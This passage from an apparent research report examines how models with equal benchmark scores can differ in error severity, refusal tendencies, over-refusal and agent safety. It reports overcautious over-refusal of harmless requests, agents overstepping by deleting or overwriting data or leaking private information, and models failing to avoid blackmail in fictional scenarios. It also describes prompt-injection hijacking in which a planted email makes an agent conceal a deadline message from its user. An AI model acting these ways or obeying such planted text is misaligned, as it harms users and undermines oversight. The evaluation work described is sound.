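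In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, the 41 ability-matched pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, which is more than noise would explain. Of 8,911 pairs, only these 41 could not be separated by the 40-item test. In 24 of them, the two models were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer, and in 17 they came from different developers. The two rerun rates were 25%, for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 2.8%. If the lower rate held on all the other benchmarks, reruns would explain only about 320 of the 1,052 disagreements.

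Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used these differences to identify models, which showed that many of the differences persist. They collected new answers from 16 online services on 500 items each and matched them to earlier answers from known models, correctly identifying 13 of 14 distinct models. Two services with different names agreed with each other slightly more often than either agreed with its own earlier answers, which suggests that both were running the same model. Another service's results changed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items within two months, far more than reruns would explain. Two named models that tie on a benchmark may therefore no longer tie after a provider changes the model behind one of the names.

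Persistent disagreements can also be harmless when they come from the test format. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of Mistral 7B on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On 250 questions about humorous edits to names, the versions got 109 and 113 right. But one did about 30 points better on questions whose correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better on those whose correct option was C. If the cause is a preference for certain letters, the difference will probably disappear in uses without lettered options. The similar totals would then also be partly an accident of how many correct answers the test had under each letter.

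Other disagreements in the same data depend on the subject matter. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models with 70 billion parameters, differed by seven correct answers across all 5,761 BBH items. OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in the right order, and Smaug did better at logical puzzles about three objects. A buyer who needs one of these skills has a reason to prefer one model, but can't tell which from the total score. Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

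The scoring program can also cause churn. Singh changed the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% even though the text was the same. For that model, changes to the test set-up altered about as many results as compression did. Two models can be compared item by item only if the same program scores them in the same way.

Dutta and colleagues' work suggests that churn can be harmless or harmful. Compression mostly changed answers where the two best options were nearly tied, and a slight rewording of those questions might change either model's answer too. If the items are like the intended use and all errors are about equally serious, it makes little difference which borderline items a model gets right. But the compressed models with many changed answers also did noticeably worse than the originals in free-form conversation,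 a decline that showed up in churn but not in multiple-choice accuracy.

On a critical item, noise can include serious failures even when two models are equal. If each model refuses a dangerous request half the time, their disagreements on it are pure noise and the claim of parity is true, but both models still fail half the time.

### Severity within equal error rates

An equivalence test counts every item equally, so two models can pass it even when their errors have very different consequences. In the earlier example with 990 routine and 10 critical items, both models scored 95%, but model B failed all the critical items and model A failed none. If B's 40 routine errors are all among A's 50, each model fails ten items that the other passes. Churn is then 2%, and the models pass the equivalence test with a margin of one point.

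To detect this, an evaluator has to grade the errors. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, did so with 10,000 factual questions and 21 open-weight models. Two language models judged each answer on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (an invention presented as fact, such as a court case that never happened), in steps of half a point. Wang then summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

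log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b is the slope of the severity tail. With b = 1, errors become ten times rarer for each extra point of severity. With b = 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of the errors are severe.

Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for b. That count uses scores that Wang describes as a human consensus, and it falls to 31 with the language models' scores alone. Wang concludes that severity carries information that the error rate lacks. This is possible, since the error rate depends only on the number of errors, but it is less clear whether the slope measures that information well.

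The table shows two pairs of language models with similar error rates. The figures come from the models' scores on the first 4,000 questions, and a severe error is one with a score of at least 3.

| Model | Error rate | Slope b | Severe errors per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 4,260 |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 58.9% | 0.906 | 7,574 |
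| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 3,252 |

The pair in the first two rows is Wang's main example. Each model made about 17 severe errors, although their slopes suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 has a far heavier tail. This is because Wang fits each slope only to errors above a cutoff that varies by model. On the full set of questions, the cutoff was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which includes all 5,548 of its errors, and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, which includes 231 of its 5,700. The two slopes therefore cover different ranges of severity. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ministral-14B's slope is 0.534, lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's, which reverses the order of the two models.

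The other pair is a better example, because Mistral-Medium-3 made about 30 severe errors and Qwen3-Next-80B made about 13. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. Across all 10,000 questions, the judges gave a score of at least 2.5 to 135 of Mistral-Medium-3's answers and 106 of Qwen3-Next-80B's. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Slopes can also miss a large gap in severe errors. On the full set, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had similar error rates (55.8% and 56.4%). Gemma made 371 severe errors and Mistral made 41, yet the intervals for their slopes overlap. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because the second judge often failed to return a score for the smallest models.

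Wang also counted severe errors directly, which avoids the problem with cutoffs. Among the pairs with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in these counts after a correction for the number of comparisons. This is better evidence than the slopes that equal error rates can conceal unequal numbers of severe errors, but it still depends on the judges.

Agreement between the judges was weak. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, single judges reached 0.37 and the average of two reached 0.55, while the average of three human experts, who graded a sample of 519 answers, reached 0.85. In a separate check of 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only two of the judges' nine scores of 3 or more. The judges were also too harsh more often on some models than on others. Among answers they scored at exactly 2, a human thought the score was far too severe for 15% to 55% of them, depending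 on the model. Some of the 58 differences could therefore reflect the judges' reactions to a model's writing style. For instance, long answers with many qualifications often got harsher scores than they deserved.

Wang reports that the slope failed several further checks, including one on model size. Among models that use all their parameters for every word, larger ones had lower slopes, with a correlation of −0.56, which would mean that their errors are more often severe. With a fixed cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation became +0.84. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher share of their errors are severe fabrications. That may be right, but a buyer asking whether a larger model is safer would get opposite answers from the two cutoffs.

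The slope also depended on how finely the scale was divided. The correlation between the old and new rankings of the models was 0.43 when the nine severity levels were merged into seven, and 0.16 when they were merged into five. Wang had set a minimum of 0.85 in advance. Human raters and judges both used the half-point levels less often than the whole ones, so the ranking relies heavily on the distinctions that graders made least often.

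The most important test for rare, high-stakes situations was whether errors on easy questions predict severe errors on hard ones. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest levels of question and extrapolated to predict severe errors on the two hardest. The predictions ranked the models only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44 against a target of 0.75. They were too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and none was too high by that much. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the size of this increase could not be predicted from the easy questions.

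Severe errors may also differ in kind from mild ones, which would make extrapolation harder still. The human experts sorted the errors in their sample by cause. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. Two models that are equally good at recalling facts need not be equally prone to inventing them. (The section "Refusing dangerous requests: a separate trait from capability" covers the traits behind safety scores.)

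### The average of the worst cases

Financial risk managers often summarise the tail of a loss distribution with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which doesn't require estimating the tail's slope. At the 95% level, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose model A causes a harm of 1 on each of 1,000 prompts, while model B causes no harm on 950 of them and a harm of 20 on the other 50. Both have an average harm of 1, but the CVaR is 1 for A and 20 for B.

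*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied this measure to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models graded each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers converted each grade h into −log(1 − h) and added the four results, so a grade close to 1 contributes far more than several moderate ones. The totals can be used to compare models, but they aren't probabilities of harm.

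Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same average risk, at 0.46 and 0.45. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on CVaR, the average risk in the worst 5% of cases, at 3.78 against 3.50. This is a weak example of similar averages hiding a difference, because the CVaR gap is only 8% and the 95% intervals (3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini and 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude) overlap over much of their range. Both models answered the same prompts, so the difference could still be real despite the overlap, but it would be small.

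Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but no two of their 11 models fit that description. Ranking the models by average risk and by CVaR gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. This is probably because their average already takes severity into account. The worst 5% of prompts contribute about 38% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's average risk and 42% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so two models could hardly have equal averages and very different tails unless the rest of their answers differed in the opposite direction. A pass/fail score ignores severity, so two models can have equal scores even if their worst failures differ greatly in severity.

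CVaR is also limited by the number of prompts. With 901 prompts, the worst 5% is about 45 answers, which is enough to describe failures that happen in a few percent of cases. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests has only about a 9% chance of appearing in the test, and if it doesn't appear, neither CVaR nor the average will reflect it.

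## Refusing dangerous requests: a separate trait from capability

Almost any language model can refuse a dangerous request, since a refusal takes only a sentence. Models differ far more in how often they refuse. This is a difference in disposition, or what a model tends to do, rather than in ability. The argument that equal scores imply equal behaviour relied on the assumption that one ability, θ, determines the result on every item, including dangerous requests. If refusal depends on a separate trait, two models can have equal abilities and still differ widely in how often they refuse.

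### Two traits in one formula

Item response theory can include more than one trait. With two, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + c)

Here θ₁ could be capability and θ₂ the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item has a separate discrimination for each trait, a₁ and a₂, and the constant c sets how easy the item is. This c is not the guessing floor of the earlier formula. When a₂ = 0, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model, with c = −a₁b.

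Suppose models A and B both have θ₁ = 2, but θ₂ is 1 for A and −1 for B. On an item with a₂ = 0, such as a maths problem, θ₂ drops out and the two models have the same chance. On a dangerous request with a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 2 and c = 2, their chances of refusing are

A: σ(0.4 + 2 + 2) = σ(4.4) ≈ 99%

B: σ(0.4 − 2 + 2) = σ(0.4) ≈ 60%

Out of 1,000 such requests, A would comply with about 12 and B with about 401. Making B more capable would hardly help, because each unit of θ₁ adds only 0.2 to the sum. B would need 20 more units to match A.

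Adding more or harder maths problems can't reveal this difference, because an item's information about θ₂ is a₂²P(1 − P), and a₂ is zero for maths problems.

A benchmark that measures both traits can also hide the difference between two models. If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 on every item, a model's expected score depends only on the sum θ₁ + θ₂. A model with traits (2, −1) then has the same expected score as a model with traits (−1, 2), although the first would refuse the dangerous request 60% of the time and the second 99.7%.

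If θ₁ and θ₂ always rose and fell together, a tie in capability would still predict a tie in refusals. Finding out how closely they are related requires data.

### The common factor in capability scores

The assumption of a single trait holds fairly well for tests of capability. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

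*One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses the scores of recent leading models. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 79.4% of the variance. No other component is larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks, where one factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

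A factor that explains 79.4% of the variance correlates at about 0.89 with a typical benchmark. By the earlier formula for tied models, two models with equal values of that factor would differ on the benchmark by about 45% as much as two models picked at random. This is good reason to expect models that tie on one capability test to score similarly on another. It helps less when choosing among leading models, because they already have similar values of the common factor and most of their remaining differences come from other factors.

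Some studies find more than one factor in benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and another that found a single factor explaining 65.6% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component seem to be good at agent tasks but poor at vision and maths.

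All of these benchmarks measure skill, so their agreement is no evidence about how a model responds to a request that it could fulfil but should refuse.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction but calls a disposition a propensity. The two need different formulas because more capability shouldn't lower a model's chance of passing an item, but a model can have too much of a disposition as well as too little.

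Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 bet has the highest expected value. A reckless model may take the $500 bet and a timid one the certain $10, and both would be wrong. Their formula therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

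P = K · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

For this item, θ is risk aversion. The limits L and U mark the ideal band. A model inside the band usually passes, and a model at either limit has about a 50% chance of passing. The factor K raises the curve's peak to 1, and the researchers also make the curves steeper when the band is narrow.

In the betting example, the band runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope of 1, a reckless model at θ = −4 and a timid one at θ = 2 would each pass about 17% of the time. On an item that calls for more caution, with a band from 1 to 5, the timid model would pass about 90% of the time and the reckless one almost never. Two models with opposite dispositions can therefore get the same score, whereas under the ordinary two-parameter formula, equal scores on a long test imply nearly equal θ.

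Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four dispositions in 12 models, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts, the instructions given to a model before a conversation, to push each model towards one extreme or the other. In most cases, the correlation between the prompt and the measured disposition was at least 0.9. Two copies of the same model can therefore have very different dispositions if their operators give them different instructions.

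The researchers predicted results on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, each time fitting the model without the benchmark being predicted. Adding dispositions to 18 measures of capability improved the predictions only slightly, raising the AUC by a statistically significant 0.019 on average. Exam questions probably leave little room for a disposition to affect the answer, so equal exam scores are weak evidence of equal dispositions.

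### Risk attitudes at small and large stakes

If dispositions are stable, models that score equally on a direct test of a disposition might also behave alike in new situations. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone, triaging patients and investing money. Each model first rated the danger and then chose an action, so the researchers could compare how boldly the models acted at the same perceived risk.

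Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Five models would rank in the same order in three tasks by chance only about once in 14,400 times, so chance is a poor explanation, even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out. But six models are too few to estimate how often a new one would behave like Grok 4.

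*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices at small stakes predict choices at large ones. It gave each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, and estimated the sure amount at which the model was indifferent. The gamble's expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how much of that value each model would give up for certainty.

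| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

With $10 at stake, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 8B were both about neutral towards risk. With $10 million at stake, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about $800,000 for certainty, and Qwen3 8B at most $400,000. A trial at small stakes would have underestimated how cautious all four frontier models were at large stakes. It would have shown more reliably which of those four were alike, because they stayed in the same order, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 were close at both ends of the range.

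Those two models behaved differently when the choice had a realistic setting. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 scenarios, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was strongly risk-averse in only one, an investment decision. In another scenario, an AI system chooses between a guaranteed share of decisions that it may make without human review and a gamble in which that share averages 45 in 100. In sample answers, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 in 100, while Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 in 100.

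The bets all had even odds, so they don't test how a model treats a tiny chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

### How many traits safety scores contain

Multi-trait models can also show how closely refusal follows capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyses the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers didn't specify what each benchmark was meant to test. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which they identify as general reasoning and safety.

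The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The sign of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so the table reverses Ai2's sign for safety so that a positive figure means safer models score higher.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answering exam questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
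| StrongREJECT | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

General reasoning has a correlation of 0.32 with HarmBench scores, so a tie in general reasoning would reduce the typical HarmBench gap between two models by only 5%. A tie on BBQ, which people commonly group with safety benchmarks, is mainly evidence of equal reasoning. These results depend on the choice of benchmarks, ten of which came from a safety suite, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

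Some dispositions may get worse as capability rises. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models' scores on knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher scores tended to complete more customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60) but to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

Safety also seems to involve several traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks and analysed the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. In the recent capability studies, a single factor explained 75% to 79%, although the comparison is rough because the methods differ.

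The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm (0.65). Only some of the statistical criteria indicate that the third factor is needed, so the firmer conclusion is that there are at least two.

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, or declining harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refuse dangerous requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

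*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that validating one safety benchmark against another makes little sense, because they target different kinds of harm rather than a single competence. This argument fits the weak relation between strictness and truthfulness, but it seems too strong for two tests of the same behaviour, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

A single refusal benchmark can still combine several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, started with four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests. The 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of items on three of the sets, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

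The best one-trait model of the HarmBench results assigned a typical probability of about 72% to the actual outcomes of held-out items. Using separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. A simpler one-trait model reached only 63%, but adding a guessing floor removed most of its shortfall, so comparing against it exaggerates the need for more traits. Ai2 also found that the copyright questions were much less related to safety than the rest of HarmBench. Two models could therefore tie on HarmBench because one is better at refusing dangerous requests and the other is better at withholding copyrighted text.

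Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall refusal ability. On a few items, one developer's models did better than the other's. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on the relevant part of the benchmark, although real differences between the developers may remain. Equal scores on the relevant part of a benchmark are probably better evidence than equal total scores for predicting whether models will refuse a particular kind of request.

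### Equal averages with opposite faults

Suppose a safety score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 55% |
| Harmless requests answered | 55% | 95% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

The strict model complies with 50 harmful requests in 1,000 and the lenient one with 450, but both score 75%. The negative correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found suggest that such ties are plausible, since models that do better on one half of this kind of score tend to do worse on the other.

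In their data, the average correlation between abilities on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised it to 0.78. Combining the three scores after this reversal gives a coherent measure of strictness, but the measure also rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so a higher value isn't always better. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately avoids the problems of combining the scores with or without the reversal.

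Overall refusal rates can mislead in the same way. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design, in matched sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a strictly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

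The researchers used Youden's J, the refusal rate on high-risk prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, to measure how well each model distinguished between risk levels. A model that refuses half of each kind has a J of 0, while one that refuses 80% of high-risk prompts and 20% of harmless ones has a J of 0.6. Both models refuse half of all prompts if the two kinds are equally common.

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions did, and it was no better at detecting high-risk prompts. Even the high-risk prompts describe legitimate research, so a high J shows that a model responds to the risk level, but not necessarily that its refusals were right.

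### Comparing products as well as models

CAISI tested safeguards as well as skills in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent must develop a working exploit. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

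Security researchers develop exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model isn't clearly wrong to accept these tasks. But CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2's safeguards depend heavily on whether the user states a malicious purpose. If another model refused the openly malicious requests equally often, that would be weak evidence that it also accepts exploit development.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. It had tied with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, so similar science scores went with different responses to sensitive questions. (CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, not whether their answers were correct.)

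Part of this difference may come from software outside the model. Developers of closed models can add system-level safeguards, such as a separate classifier that screens requests in a particular field. CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with these filters off and their safeguards with the filters on, as the public would use them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as a user who downloads the model might. The safeguard tests therefore compare whole products, including any filters, and don't show whether a refusal came from the closed model or its filters.

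That is the right comparison for someone choosing between those products. It may not apply to a company that adds its own filter to GLM-5.2, or to customers of Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test. It doesn't apply to someone who modifies GLM-5.2's weights to remove its refusals, which is possible with any open-weight model.

Weidener and colleagues found signs of a similar effect. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere (95% interval roughly 6 to 78, after allowing for the small number of models). Almost all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, which suggests a standard safeguard more than case-by-case judgement.

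The researchers also tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Two models that refuse equally often under one system prompt may therefore differ greatly under another.

### Predicting other refusal tests and refusals in use

A model's score on one refusal benchmark can predict its score on another that measures the same behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so when two models tie on one, the typical gap between their scores on the other shrinks by a little over half. The models can still answer individual items differently, as ability-matched pairs did on about a fifth of items.

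Chatbot refusal tests can also predict how models behave as agents. Wang, Han and colleagues compared scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, with scores on StrongREJECT prompts placed in templates designed to get around refusals. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge scores. Resampling the developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so the relation could be weak or nearly perfect.

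Models that score alike on a test of one safety behaviour can score very differently on a test of another. Llama-3.1-70B and o3-mini had nearly equal safety scores on AgentHarm, at 0.78 and 0.77. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in its data, they scored 0.35 and 0.87.

AgentHarm's score also mixes disposition with capability because it doesn't count refusals separately. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score, 0.89, but one of the lowest scores on GPQA. If two models tie because one refuses and the other lacks the skill to do the task, improving only their skills could make the second one dangerous.

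Refusals in real use are harder to predict than refusals on another test. A high correlation between tests shows that stricter models tend to stay stricter, but it doesn't show how often any of them will refuse in use. Benchmark requests often state a harmful aim, whereas a real attacker can conceal it, spread the work over several sessions or switch to a language in which the model's guardrails are weaker. An attacker can also repeat the same query until it works (discussed in "Failures too rare to count").

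Refusal rates also don't measure harm directly. Yu and colleagues criticise safety benchmarks for treating the two as the same, and point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. Users may find refused information elsewhere, or be unable to use the answers they get.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that their short tests can reproduce a full benchmark's score with a few well-chosen items, but that this doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. To check this, an evaluator would need to compare benchmark scores with responses to real requests that people had graded for harmfulness. Both would have to use the same product and system prompt, and the comparison would need to include enough models to estimate how large the prediction errors are.

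## Web and computer-use agents

Most refusal tests score what a model writes, but an agent also acts. A web or computer-use agent is a language model that operates software for a user. At each step, it receives the user's instruction and the current state of the screen, usually as a screenshot, a list of the elements on the page, or both. It then chooses an action, such as a click or a keystroke. A program called a harness or scaffold runs this loop and supplies the model's tools and standing instructions.

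Tests of these agents usually check whether the software ends up in the state the user asked for. This check can miss side effects. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the YouTube entries removed from a browser's history. An agent that clears the whole history passes, because no YouTube entries remain, but the user has lost the rest of the history.

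Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence but can't undo a payment or recall an email that an agent has already sent.

An agent may also obey someone other than the user. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The summary looks plausible, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

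### Success crossed with safety

Recording both success and safety for every run gives four possible outcomes. Suppose two agents, A and B, each complete 700 of 1,000 tasks, and 10% of each agent's failures are unsafe, but 2% of A's successes are unsafe compared with 20% of B's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 686 | 560 |
| Unsafe success | 14 | 140 |
| Safe failure | 270 | 270 |
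| Unsafe failure | 30 | 30 |
| All unsafe runs | 44 | 170 |

The success score adds the first two rows, so the agents both score 70%, although B has ten times as many unsafe successes. Unsafe successes may also be the hardest runs to catch, since a user has less reason to check a task that looks finished.

Unsafe failures matter too. If all of B's failures were safe and 42% of A's were unsafe, each agent would have 140 unsafe runs.

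Separate rates for success and safety aren't enough to fill in the table. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and behaves safely on 80%, it could succeed safely on anywhere from 50% to 70% of them. In general, with success rate s and safety rate r, the rate of safe success lies between s + r − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of s and r.

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for two web agents working on copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The agents were GPT-5 and AWM, which saves useful routines from past tasks. The researchers used a language model to add risks, such as leaking private data, to ordinary tasks. Neither the user nor the site was malicious.

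GPT-5 and AWM had nearly equal success rates, at 24.6% and 24.8%. About 61% of GPT-5's successes and 56% of AWM's were unsafe, so in this case similar success rates did come with similar safety. But both agents score much lower when only safe successes count, at 9.6% for GPT-5 and 11.0% for AWM. These rates come from tasks designed to be risky, and GPT-5 also wrote the tasks and judged many of the results. GPT-5 had the benchmark's highest rate of unsafe success, 41% of runs, when planning the actions of a simulated household robot.

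### Harm without an attacker

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested safety separately from skill by starting with desktop tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They kept each instruction the same but changed the files or settings around it so that a tempting shortcut would do damage, while always leaving a safe way to finish the task.

The agent completed all 45 modified tasks, so an ordinary success score would have been 100%. But it broke a safety condition in 17 of them (37.8%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 52%). It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something it should have kept.

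The researchers then had a second model check each action before the agent took it. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, while safe completions stayed at 28. The checker had judged 79.9% of isolated actions correctly, but it did much worse on actions taken from the modified tasks.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's results show that two agents with perfect success scores could differ greatly in safety. They tested only one agent, so we can't tell from their results how much such agents usually differ.

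*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models as personal assistants working with email, calendars, files and other services. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the highest overall score, 76.0, but scored 51.3 on the safety cases. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower overall (74.7 and 72.9) but higher on the safety cases (59.5 and 58.6).

This reversal is weak evidence, because there were only 12 safety cases and an eight-point gap equals about one case. The safety score also starts from task completion and subtracts a penalty for each violation, so an agent can lose points by failing a task without doing any harm.

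In the recorded runs, unsafe behaviour by capable agents often came from doing too much, such as gathering more information than the task needed and then passing on something private. Some models instead worked out the right action but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form, which counted as a failure. A skilled but cautious agent could therefore have the same success score as a less skilled but careless one.

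### Instructions planted by an attacker

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported the results of a public competition to hijack agents. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. The attacker controlled part of one email, page or file, could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final message hid what had happened.

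Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the computer-use scenarios alone, the rates against these two models were 1.1% and 16.2%. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are more useful for comparing models than for forecasting attacks in use. Real attackers usually know less about the agent's task. On the other hand, they may be able to adapt over several exchanges, which the competition didn't allow. Participants also chose which models to attack, although they saw only random names and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. (The effect of repeated attempts is under "Failures too rare to count".)

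Capability predicted these results poorly. The correlation between attack success and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.29. By the earlier formula for tied models, a correlation of −0.31 means a tie on GPQA Diamond reduces the typical gap in attack success by only 5%. Even a correlation of −0.73 would reduce it by about a third.

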